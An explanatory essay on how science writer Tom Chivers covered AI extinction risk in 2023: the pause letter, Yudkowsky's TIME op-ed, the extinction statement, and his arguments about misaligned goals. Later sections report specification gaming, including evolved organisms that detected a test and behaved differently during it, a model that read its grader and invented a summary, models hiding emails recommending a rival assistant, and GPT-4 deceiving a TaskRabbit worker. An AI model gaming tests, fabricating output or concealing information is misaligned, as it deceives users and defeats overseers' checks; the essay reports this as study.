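# Tom Chivers on AI risk in 2023: the pause letter, Yudkowsky's TIME op-ed and the extinction statement

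## Who is Tom Chivers, and what happened in AI between March and May 2023?

Tom Chivers is a British science writer who in 2023 wrote Flagship, the daily news briefing of the online news company Semafor. In 2019 he had published a book about a small community who feared that advanced artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity. That fear became front-page news in the spring of 2023. On 29 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, released an open letter (the pause letter) asking AI companies to pause training their largest systems. The same day TIME ran an article (the TIME op-ed) by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought a pause was far too little and wanted governments to shut down large-scale AI training everywhere. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a one-sentence warning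 about extinction (the extinction statement), signed by leading AI scientists and company heads.

In *A.I. risk for dummies*, an April interview with the journalist Ian Leslie (2023), Chivers defined existential risk as the risk of human extinction or any equally bad outcome in which humanity permanently loses its future. He thought even nuclear war would probably not qualify, because some people would survive. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. The rationalists are the community, much of it on the website LessWrong, that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings. They try to reason better by studying their own biases and thinking in probabilities, and they have long worried about advanced AI.

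### Chivers's career and his book

Chivers worked at the Daily Telegraph from 2007 to 2014 and joined BuzzFeed UK as a science writer in 2015, according to *Tom Chivers*, his contributor biography at The Transmitter. He went freelance in January 2018, taking voluntary redundancy because BuzzFeed was cutting staff and he had a book to write. He called this a "half-jump half-push situation" in March 2021, when he answered readers' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. By then he was science editor of UnHerd, a British comment and analysis site, and he described himself as mainly an opinion writer, with some experience of news reporting. He moved to the i, a national daily newspaper, in February 2022, according to *Chivers joins The i Paper as science writer* (Ahmed, 2022). He had moved to Semafor by 1 April 2023, when Leslie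 introduced him as the writer of its daily briefing. His author page, *Tom Chivers*, gives his job there as lead writer of Flagship.

The book's working title was *The Rationalists*. It came out in 2019 as *The AI Does Not Hate You* and was renamed *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* for the paperback, which his literary agency, Janklow & Nesbit UK, dates to 2021 on its page *Tom Chivers*. Chivers told the forum's readers that a new editor had decided the book "wasn't really centrally about AI", and he suspected that poor sales had something to do with the new title. The 2019 title comes from Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it could use for something else. The danger he had in mind was that a powerful system pursuing some other goal would destroy people as a side effect, without any malice.

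For the book, Chivers interviewed many of the community's leading figures in person (Yudkowsky would answer only technical questions, over Skype) and tried to decide how seriously to take them. He concluded, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) reproduced, that AI would not "definitely" destroy humanity, but that the chance was not small enough to ignore. He was also glad that the rationalists had made "sensible, grown-up people" discuss the subject. In the same passage, he saw a "small but non-negligible probability" that people will one day look back and conclude that Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and their online circles had saved the world. He gave no figure there for the probability of extinction itself.

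Reviewers disagreed more about the book's execution than about its fairness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Book Review*, an essay of October 2019, called it nearly the only outsider's account that judged the rationalists' ideas as true or false rather than as quirky or offensive. He predicted that the main complaint would be that Chivers was so sympathetic he must be "a closet rationalist himself". Poole (2019), in the Spectator review *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, found the book "rather dishevelled" but accepted its central point, comparing AI to an asteroid strike, which is unlikely but still worth attention. A member of the movement, in a post titled *Book review*, thought Chivers had covered nearly all of the case that a lay reader could follow. The one real gap was that he gave only vague hints about why other AIs could not stop a single bad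 one. When the forum's readers asked Chivers whether he was a rationalist, he settled on "rationalist-adjacent". By the events of 2023, then, he knew the arguments unusually well and had already decided that they deserved a hearing.

### The pause letter

OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could answer questions and write passable prose on almost any subject, in November 2022. Microsoft put similar technology into its Bing search engine in February 2023, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that did well on standardised tests written for people. OpenAI's safety document described how a tester had got GPT-4 to trick a worker on the TaskRabbit odd-jobs site into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. Readers could now try a technology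 that had seemed remote, and large companies were racing to sell it.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. The rules were to be strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic content, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research and for coping with economic disruption.

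Two days later the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), which answered common objections and clarified some of the letter's vague points. The institute said "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean any training run that used more than a set amount of computation, since most researchers treat computation as a fair proxy for a model's power. Existing products could stay on the market, and most research could continue. The institute argued that six months was too short for rival countries to catch up. It conceded that the regulatory measures would take longer than six months, but hoped the pause would help build the political will for them.

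The letter cited an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines flood the media with falsehoods, automate even fulfilling jobs, and develop nonhuman minds that might come to "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It said such decisions should not be left to unelected technology executives. It also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power behind them. The letter agreed and added, "That point is now." It pointed to human cloning and changes to the human germline as precedents that societies had chosen to hold back.

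The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter. Leslie attributed the letter's vagueness to disagreement among the signatories about what the risks were, which seems right given who they were. The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Both signed, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about how fast AI was advancing, also signed. According to Chivers, Marcus thought even a 1% chance of catastrophe was worth attention.

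Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on the day of release. Two days later, the institute's newsletter *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023) reported over 30,000, and by August 2026 the total was 31,810. If both figures are right, nearly everyone who signed did so in the first few days. The total may be unreliable, though, because someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release and pranksters added people who had never signed. The institute then vouched only for the names at the top of its list.

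The labs did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. In 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

### Yudkowsky's TIME op-ed

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed the letter. He did not sign it because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

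He thought the important question was what happens after AI becomes smarter than people, not the "human-competitive intelligence" the letter worried about. A lab might build a smarter-than-human system without noticing, he argued. An AI could in principle be made to care about people, but nobody knows how, so a smarter-than-human system built now would probably not do what its makers want or care about human life. People would lose any conflict with it, as a ten-year-old would lose at chess to a top chess program. It would not stay confined to computers for long, because laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email to them, and a clever enough system could use such a service to build artificial life forms. He concluded that if anyone builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. He called this "the obvious thing that would happen"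 and said that many researchers who knew the subject expected it too.

Yudkowsky also thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long as the sixty-plus years between the first work on AI and the systems of 2023. Engineers can usually learn from their failures, but he argued that a failure on the "first really critical try" would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He saw no adequate plan at the leading companies. He said that OpenAI intended to have future AI systems do the safety research, and that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had no plan at all. He added that many researchers privately shared his fears but kept working because others would carry on if they quit.

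Yudkowsky's case for near-certain death depends heavily on the first-try claim. Weaker systems can fail in ways that people survive, and engineers can study those failures. He has to assume that these lessons will not carry over to a system smarter than its makers. The op-ed offers little argument for that assumption, and little evidence of how many researchers agreed with him. The weaker conclusion, that nobody in 2023 knew how to make such a system safe, needs much less support.

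Based on his estimate of the danger, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI models, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the cap over the years as training algorithms became more efficient.

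Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a war. He wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

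Some readers took this as a call for violence, or even for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Yudkowsky answered in notes of 30 and 31 March. He distinguished unlawful violence from the lawful force behind every law and treaty, and said he had wanted to be honest about the cost. He meant that states should bomb the datacentre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and he still opposed the first use of nuclear weapons. He granted that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them and that striking an outsider would be extraordinary, but he cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. A purely voluntary treaty could not work on his premises, because a single holdout could kill everyone. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

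### The extinction statement

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a short text that people with very different views could sign. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. People were by then discussing many urgent risks from AI, but the organisers thought it could still be hard to voice concern about the most severe ones, and they kept the statement brief in the hope of making that easier. They also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously.

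The statement's list of names was more striking than the pause letter's because it included the heads of leading AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed. So did Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio. Bengio and Russell signed again. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed executives from Microsoft, professors from Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. The organisers had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so they avoided the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

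Unlike the pause letter, the statement contains no request for a specific action. It has no deadline, limit on training or proposed regulator, and it names nobody who should act. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of putting "guardrails" and institutions in place and of an effort like the one against nuclear war, but he didn't name a measure either. This lack of specifics probably explains much of the statement's reach, since a chief executive could sign it and still start a larger training run. The signatures are therefore good evidence that senior people in the field were willing to call extinction a serious risk in public, but little evidence of what they thought should be done about it or how likely they believed it to be. Critics also complained that such warnings drew attention away from the harms AI was already doing.

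## What did Chivers report about the three documents?

Most of Chivers's known coverage of AI in the spring of 2023 was in Flagship, where the short news items had no individual bylines. Some issues had his name and a greeting at the top, others had no name there, and each ended with a list of the people who had worked on it. Five people signed the 29 March issue: Chivers, Prashant Rao, Preeti Jha, Jeronimo Gonzalez and J.D. Capelouto. Any of them could have written or edited a given item. Chivers's name on an issue is good evidence that he worked on it, and as lead writer he probably had a large say in its contents, but it doesn't prove that he wrote a particular sentence. Issues he didn't sign shouldn't count as his.

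The briefing was already giving AI a lot of space before the pause letter came out. Chivers's *Dumpling diplomacy* (2023), the Flagship of 22 March, put a new generation of AI tools first in its summary of the day's news, above Xi Jinping's visit to Moscow.

### The pause letter

The pause letter was the first of eleven items in Chivers's Flagship of 29 March 2023, above a Chinese threat to retaliate if Taiwan's president met the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The item mentioned Musk, Apple's co-founder and "top artificial intelligence researchers" among the signatories. It quoted the letter's warning about machines that might replace people, and explained that the six-month pause would give everyone time to decide whether building them was a good idea. It ended with a Goldman Sachs report suggesting that generative AI could automate the equivalent of 300 million jobs, especially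 in legal and administrative work.

The item took no side and quoted no critics. It was only about a hundred words long, so the team left out much of the letter's content, including the Future of Life Institute, the shared safety rules and the call for governments to step in if the labs refused. They also described the proposed pause slightly inaccurately. The headline was "Pause AI research, say AI researchers", though most research could have continued. The text below it was closer ("stop training powerful AIs") but left out the GPT-4 threshold.

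The Goldman Sachs figure was relevant because the letter had also brought up job losses, but someone who read only this item could easily have thought the letter was mostly about work. The rest of the issue's AI coverage was about effects people could already see. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, had fired almost its entire Indian engineering team, and Flagship suggested that GitHub's new GPT-4-powered coding tool might be one reason. A shorter piece described how the image generator Midjourney gave samurai and Egyptian warriors the wide grins of modern Americans posing for a photo.

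Two other articles from that day could easily be mistaken for Chivers's work. One was Semafor's full news story, *Elon Musk signs open letter calling for a pause on AI training*, by his Flagship colleague Capelouto (2023). Capelouto named the Future of Life Institute and reported that researchers at DeepMind had signed. She also quoted Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI, who didn't agree with everything in the letter but signed because he thought the pace of the race was unsafe. She added that Musk had left OpenAI after its other founders rejected his proposal to run it himself.

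Peter Franklin, an associate editor at Chivers's former employer, UnHerd, wrote the other article (UnHerd, 2023), so it isn't evidence of what Chivers thought about a pause. Franklin agreed that the signatories' fears deserved attention but thought a pause would be a mistake because China would carry on. He compared a pause to Roosevelt halting the atom bomb in 1944 and expecting Hitler and Stalin to do the same. He wanted the British government to build up its own expertise instead.

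### The signed essay of 1 April

Chivers gave his own view three days after the letter, in Semafor's *AI will be weirder than we can imagine* (2023), his only known signed article on AI risk from that year. Semafor puts the news, the writer's opinion and the best counterargument under separate headings, and Chivers's opinion is under "Tom's view". The first weekend edition of Flagship, by Smith and Chivers (2023), ran the same text under his name. Ben Smith, Semafor's editor-in-chief, called it "Tom's essay on AI" in his introduction to the issue, which confirms that Chivers wrote it.

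The essay begins with *Memoirs of the Twentieth Century*, a 1733 book by the Irish clergyman Samuel Madden, made up of letters sent back in time from 1997. Chivers took the example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Madden's 1997 has no new technology (soldiers still fight with swords and muskets), and its great danger is that the Catholic Church controls much of the world. Madden could see the future only through the worries of his own time, and Chivers said that reading about disinformation and algorithmic bias gave him much the same impression. He accepted that both were real problems but complained that they took up so much of the discussion about AI's future.

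He supported this by listing what had changed in ten years. AI systems had once failed to tell cats from dogs, but now they recognised images better than humans and could translate, write press releases, diagnose illness and solve maths problems. He expected every job to look different in 20 years and thought there might be no jobs at all in 100. He then cited a survey in which AI researchers, on average, expected AI to have an impact as great as the industrial revolution's within a few decades. The median respondent gave about a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Chivers twice warned readers that the answers varied widely.

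The historical comparisons are vivid but do little to show that AI will be transformative. Chivers compared the AI debate of 2023 to somebody in 1805 worrying that steam engines would hurt the sailmaking trade. That worry looks foolish only because we know what steam engines went on to do. People have also expected huge changes from technologies that disappointed them. Semafor's Flagship of 22 May 2023, which Chivers signed with three colleagues, discussed one of these under the heading "Where's my flying car?" It summarised the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that the last 40 years changed life enormously and that we fail to notice because we lived through them. Smith's argument answers the sceptic better than the sailmaking comparison does, but it is also about the past. The essay's argument therefore depends mostly on the list of recent progress and the survey.

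Chivers's counterargument was that big changes take time. Factory owners first used electric motors to replace their huge central steam engines, and electricity changed manufacturing only after they redesigned the factories around many small motors. He wrote that AI might be similar. This is a good reason to expect slower effects on jobs and productivity. It has less to do with his main worry, that AI will be "incredibly powerful and yet utterly alien" and that our future depends on how well we can control it, although a slow rollout would give people more time to learn how.

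He did not say whether he supported the pause. The letter appears only in a list of further reading at the end, next to an essay by Bill Gates, and there he did include the GPT-4 threshold. By 1 April he had publicly taken a side on how much the long-term danger mattered, but he gave no view in the essay on what governments or companies should do about it. Two other pieces from that weekend come up again later: Leslie's interview with him and *The debate over AI killer robots* (Albergotti, 2023), a Semafor newsletter about the factions forming over AI's harms.

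### Hinton's departure and OpenAI's request for a regulator

Chivers's Flagship of 2 May 2023 led with Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, above the news that the US government could run out of money by 1 June. It reported that Hinton had quit to speak about the dangers of the technology he had helped create. He was worried about near-term effects such as misinformation and, in the longer term, about an existential threat to humanity. He had once thought that smarter-than-human AI was at least 30 years away, but told the New York Times, "Obviously, I no longer think that." He wanted researchers to collaborate instead of racing, and he praised Google's conduct.

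As in March, the item ended with jobs, reporting that IBM planned to replace up to 7,800 of them with AI and pause hiring in back-office roles. It quoted nobody who thought Hinton was wrong. The item summarized his statements fairly and stated the extinction worry openly, which the item on the pause letter had not done. But it didn't give his reasons for changing his mind about the timing, so readers could judge his view only by his reputation.

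Three weeks later, on 23 May 2023, Semafor's Flagship led with a story headlined "Regulate us, say AI chiefs". OpenAI's founders had called for an international agency to regulate superintelligent AI. It would be like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, and have the power to audit and inspect AI developers. The founders thought AI could outdo people at most intellectual tasks within ten years. Google's chief executive had made a more general plea in the Financial Times for good regulation.

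This item came closer to a judgement than the earlier two. It noted that big companies often support rules that keep smaller competitors out of the market, but answered that OpenAI and Google had "consistently warned of the risks of AI". That answer is only partly convincing. A long record of warnings makes it less likely that the founders had invented the danger that month to suit their business. But they could sincerely believe in the danger and still prefer regulation that would hurt their rivals, and the item included no smaller developer or outside expert who might have said so. The issue has no byline at the top and was signed by five people, including Chivers, so he may not have written this reply.

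### The extinction statement and the White House

Semafor's Flagship of 31 May 2023 put the extinction statement second of ten items, after the deal to raise the US debt ceiling. Rao, Jha and Gonzalez signed the issue and Chivers did not, so the item's wording and placement are not evidence of his views.

His colleagues wrote that AI leaders and scholars had called on politicians to treat extinction as an urgent global priority. This was a little stronger than the original, which doesn't mention politicians or use the word "urgent". More than half of the item covered AI's present harms. It reported activists' worry that the warning would overshadow such harms (the distraction objection) and gave two examples. The co-founders of a Brazilian think tank had written that poorly paid, low-skilled workers were especially exposed to job losses. The surveillance news outlet IPVM had reported that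 a Chinese company was using AI video recognition to find protest signs and demonstrators' faces and report them to the police. Critics got far more room here than in the March and early May items, but different people wrote this one, so the change isn't evidence that Chivers had changed his mind. The following weekend's edition, which Smith introduced and Chivers also did not sign, didn't mention the statement.

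There is no known signed article by Chivers from 2023 about the TIME op-ed or the extinction statement, though one could exist, perhaps in the i or the Spectator. There is also no known Flagship item on the op-ed, the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November, or the crisis later that month when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back. As a daily news briefing, Flagship very probably covered the last two, so the lack of known items doesn't suggest that Chivers had lost interest.

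The mood in Washington changed over the same two months. At a White House press briefing in late March, a reporter asked about Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people laughed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the op-ed, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians dismiss an approaching comet. When a reporter raised the extinction statement at a briefing two months later, nobody treated it as a joke. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, replied that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that its risks had to be addressed before people could benefit from it.

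The contrast is less telling than it looks, because the first question was about one theorist's extreme prediction and the second was about a mild sentence backed by company heads. Still, other people noticed the shift. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, wrote on the day of the extinction statement that 2023 was the year extinction risk "went mainstream", and pointed out that Downing Street and a White House strategy document had mentioned it. They had no motive to exaggerate how far the idea had spread, because they thought the greatest risks came from the people who controlled the technology.

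### The podcast in September

Chivers discussed the danger at much greater length in The Studies Show's *The AI apocalypse debate* (2023), released on 19 September. He and the science writer Stuart Ritchie presented the podcast, which looks at the evidence behind scientific claims. For this 71-minute episode they changed their usual format, and Ritchie played a sceptic who questioned Chivers on the arguments for an AI apocalypse. Their reading list was fairly balanced, with Chivers's book and the survey of AI researchers, but also a post by the journalist Timothy B. Lee on why he wasn't worried and two editorials from the journal Nature. One editorial argued that AI had not yet done much for chemistry, and the other that talk of doomsday was a distraction.

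Some listeners who commented on The Studies Show's website thought the hosts had been too easy on the case for worry. One objected that they had relied on timelines from an industry that had an interest in overstating its progress and had once promised that truck drivers would be obsolete by 2019. Another thought the argument resembled Pascal's wager, in which a bad enough outcome justifies acting without any evidence that it will happen. He doubted that the hosts would accept such reasoning about placebos or breastfeeding. The comparison with Pascal is loose, because a 5% chance of disaster would be worth acting on by ordinary standards. His complaint about double standards is harder to answer, since the 5% is a median of researchers' guesses.

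The longest comment compared the fear of AI to Thomas Malthus's tidy but mistaken argument of 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply. The commenter argued that if superintelligent AI would be catastrophic, slightly weaker AI should already be doing serious damage, and he knew of almost none. This was too strong even in 2023, given reports like the one about Chinese protesters. But in that case people were using AI against other people, and he was right that it would be reassuring if more capable systems showed no tendency to cause harm on their own. He recognised that his test works only if the danger grows gradually, and complained that the theory of a sudden leap in ability could not be tested in advance.

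Another listener posted results from a forecasting tournament that had put the question to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, close to the figure in Chivers's essay. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Their estimates hardly changed after the two groups read each other's reasons and worked in teams together.

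## How did Chivers explain the danger, and how likely did he say it was?

Chivers gave his fullest known explanation of why AI might kill everyone in a conversation with Leslie, who published an edited transcript on 1 April 2023, the same day as Chivers's Semafor essay. The free first part covers the basic mechanism, the range of expert opinion and the likely date of AGI, and stops just as Leslie asks why programmers can't give every AI a rule against harming people. Only paying subscribers can read Chivers's answer, along with his views on switching off a dangerous AI, how a disaster might unfold, the reasons for optimism, what governments should do, and his own family's future. A newcomer would probably suggest a rule against harm and an off switch first, so the free part gives his case for worrying without his replies to the most obvious objections.

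### The argument

Leslie asked why an AI would want to destroy people. Chivers thought it wouldn't have to want that, and said the thing to fear was its competence rather than malice. People give an AI a goal, usually a number to make as large as possible. The number is only a stand-in for what they want, because human wishes are hard to turn into a formula. A more capable system can find more ways to raise the number, including ways its designers never thought of and would hate. If it is powerful enough, it could kill everyone in the process.

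His everyday example was Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a government rewards schools for the number of pupils who get grades A to C in their GCSEs, the exams taken in England at about 16, teachers concentrate on pupils at the border between C and D and neglect the rest. The results were probably a decent guide to a school's quality before the reward was introduced. Teachers know what the government really wants, and most of them care about it too, but they still work to the target. Chivers asked what people should expect from an alien intelligence that might not care at all about what they really want.

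The school example explains well how a good measure goes bad, but the damage in schools is limited. A teacher who games the exam target will still call an ambulance for a sick child, because teachers have many other concerns. For his argument to reach extinction, Chivers needs a system with enormous power and no such concerns.

His two disaster stories assume both. In one, people ask an AI to rid the world of cancer. Curing cancer is hard for it and hacking nuclear missiles is easy, so it uses the missiles to kill everybody, which leaves no cancer cells. In the other, a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns every atom in the solar system into paperclips. Chivers called the cancer story silly, and it doesn't quite fit his own view, since he also told Leslie that some people would survive even the worst nuclear war. The survivors would still get cancer, so the AI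 would have to hunt them down as well, which he thought an AI could do. The stories show what he was afraid of, but they aren't evidence that anyone will build a system with so narrow a goal and so much power.

### The falling tower and the crashed rivals

Chivers also gave two real cases from a paper that he said had come out four or five years earlier. The paper was almost certainly *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which contains both. The Studies Show's reading list for his September podcast also includes a "preprint on evolving AI". In digital evolution, a program scores many candidate designs, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats this for many generations.

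In 1994 Karl Sims used this method to evolve simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop limbs or move like snakes, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep going. Chivers remembered the task as getting from one point to another and the winner as a tower with weights on top. Sims set no destination, and the weights may come from a separate experiment by Peter Krcah, who was breeding creatures to jump. Krcah scored them by how far off the ground the block that started lowest ended up. The creature that evolved had a heavy "head" on a long thin pole, and it kicked its foot into the air and toppled over without jumping.

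The noughts-and-crosses case comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas, where students' programs competed to get five in a row on an infinite board. Most used conventional search, but one was an evolved neural network that could choose squares very far away. When it did, its opponents expanded their internal maps of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. Chivers gave the board hundreds of squares, which is a minor error, but his statement that the algorithm "realised" its rivals would crash is misleading. Evolution kept the strange move because players that made it won, which could happen without the network having any information about its rivals' memory.

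The case therefore supports his claim that a system can defeat its designers' purpose without malice. It is weaker evidence that an AI would work out a loophole in advance, as the AI in his cancer story does. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the paper can't show how often such things happen. They did think a badly chosen score was probably the most common source of surprise in their field.

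In most of these cases the researchers noticed the trick and fixed it. Sims, for example, gave his creatures time to settle before he started measuring. Charles Ofria had more trouble stopping his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed the fast ones, but the organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves while it lasted. When he randomised the test, they evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped up their copying, so some slipped through. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates down each family line. This is closer to what worries AI researchers than either of Chivers's examples, because the test stopped being reliable. But Ofria could keep trying, while the argument for extinction depends on a failure that people don't survive, as Yudkowsky also assumed in his TIME op-ed.

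### Would an AI care about its reward?

Chivers answered the common objection that a very clever AI would understand that nobody wanted it to kill the patients. He said it might understand this and still not care, because it cares about "what maximises the number in its brain". He compared this with evolution, which favoured people who passed on more genes. People mostly don't aim to do that, but want sex and sweet food, which evolution made rewarding because they were loosely linked to having descendants.

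The comparison with natural selection weakens the claim about the reward number. Natural selection corresponds to training, and the number of descendants corresponds to the score, yet people evolved without wanting to maximise that score. If AI training works in a similar way, a trained system may care about whatever happened to go along with high reward during training, rather than about the reward number itself.

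Chivers seems to have drawn the analogy differently, so that the taste of ice cream stands for the reward number and descendants stand for what the designers really wanted. That is more consistent, but people don't maximise pleasure either. They turn down dessert, and most never try heroin even though they have heard how good it feels.

AI researchers distinguish between two problems that Chivers treated as one: outer misalignment, in which a system faithfully pursues a badly chosen measure, and inner misalignment, in which it learns a goal different from the one its training rewarded. His conclusion that designers can't count on getting what they meant holds in both cases. It may be stronger for inner misalignment, because a better measure would not be enough to fix the problem.

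The idea of a single-minded maximiser is less convincing. Goals that a system picks up by accident could be stranger than paperclips, but they could also be modest or partly kind. Evolution left people with love for their children and some sympathy for strangers, and neither is a wish to maximise descendants. The comparison with evolution is a good reason to be unsure what an advanced AI would pursue, but it isn't enough to support Chivers's flat statement that it "doesn't care what you want".

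Chivers's talk of what an AI "cares" about also invites the objection that machines don't want anything. The mathematician Timothy Gowers relied mainly on that objection when he debated Yudkowsky in January 2025. In Gowers (2026), *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, he described his earlier arguments as first thoughts that people who know the subject have already answered. Chivers's noughts-and-crosses example partly answers the objection, because the network's opponents crashed even though it probably wanted nothing.

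### Specification gaming in language models

Chivers's two real cases involved very simple programs and were more than 25 years old when he described them. Specification gaming, in which an AI system meets its literal goal in a way its designers did not want, has since become common in language models. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues found it in models playing chess, and Malmqvist found it in models playing noughts and crosses. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding.

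In one task, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, had to summarise a set of articles, but one of the files was empty. The model read the scoring program, found that the program checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. In another setting, the model worked as an email assistant and came across a message advising the user to switch to a better assistant. The researchers measured whether it hid this message more often than similar advice about a different product.

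Every model sometimes gamed its task in most of the settings. Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, gamed tasks most often, and the two Claude models did so least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%, with the largest increases in coding tasks. Telling a model not to exploit a particular flaw, or letting it give up on an impossible task, reduced the gaming substantially but did not eliminate it.

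These results are good evidence for the early steps of Chivers's argument, but only weak evidence for his idea that more capable systems find more loopholes. Models gamed their tasks more often when they had more time to reason, but in three of six cases the difference was small enough to be chance. The tests also provide little evidence about catastrophe, since the worst outcomes were things like invented summaries and false sales records.

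The tests also don't settle whether a model cares about its reward. Nobody was training the models during the tests, so there was no reward to collect, which suggests that they had carried over habits from training, much as people carried over a taste for sugar from evolution. But the instructions for several tasks described how the model would be scored, so it may have been trying to raise its score. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also cite 2025 experiments suggesting that models rewarded for exploiting flaws can become more likely to sabotage code or undermine human oversight. That seems to fit Chivers's comparison with evolution better than the idea of a machine that only maximises a number.

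### The range of odds

Chivers gave no probability of his own in the free part of the interview. He reported other people's, starting at the low end with Gary Marcus. He first said that Marcus thought a 1% chance of existential catastrophe would be worth paying attention to, but within a few sentences he summed this up as "he thinks 1%". That summary turned a view about what to do if the risk is 1% into an estimate of the risk.

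Marcus's remarks two months later fit the first version better. He told AFP that extinction fears might be "overblown" for now because the scenarios were not very concrete (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). He had signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement. He was more worried about people building systems they couldn't control well, disinformation in elections, and somebody using AI to provoke a conflict that could escalate to nuclear war.

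Chivers used dice to make small probabilities easier to picture, and his arithmetic was right. The chance of three sixes in a row is 1 in 216, or about 0.5%, so a 1% risk is roughly twice as likely. He also said that many people he took seriously put the risk at the level of double ones "or higher", which is a 1 in 36 chance, or 2.8%. That comparison is cautious, because he attributed estimates of 5% to 15% to AI researchers, and 15% is close to the chance of rolling a six with a single die.

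Chivers placed Scott Alexander higher, at 33%. Alexander had said he was more optimistic than most people he spoke to. Chivers gave no number for Yudkowsky and pointed instead to the post "Death with Dignity", which he summarised as saying that we have lost and are all going to die. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) noted that the post came out on 1 April 2022 and was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but the TIME op-ed leaves little doubt that Yudkowsky meant it.

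*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of disaster as above 95%, and that of Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, as below 0.01%. Its figures are only roughly comparable because they use different definitions of disaster, but they suggest that the 1% Chivers gave for the sceptical end of his range was too high. A sceptic's estimate could be a hundred times lower.

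### The surveys behind the 5% to 15%

Chivers didn't name his source for the researchers' odds. The best match is the 2022 round of a survey series led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published the results of the 2023 round and compared them with those from 2022:

| What researchers gave a probability for | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
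|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
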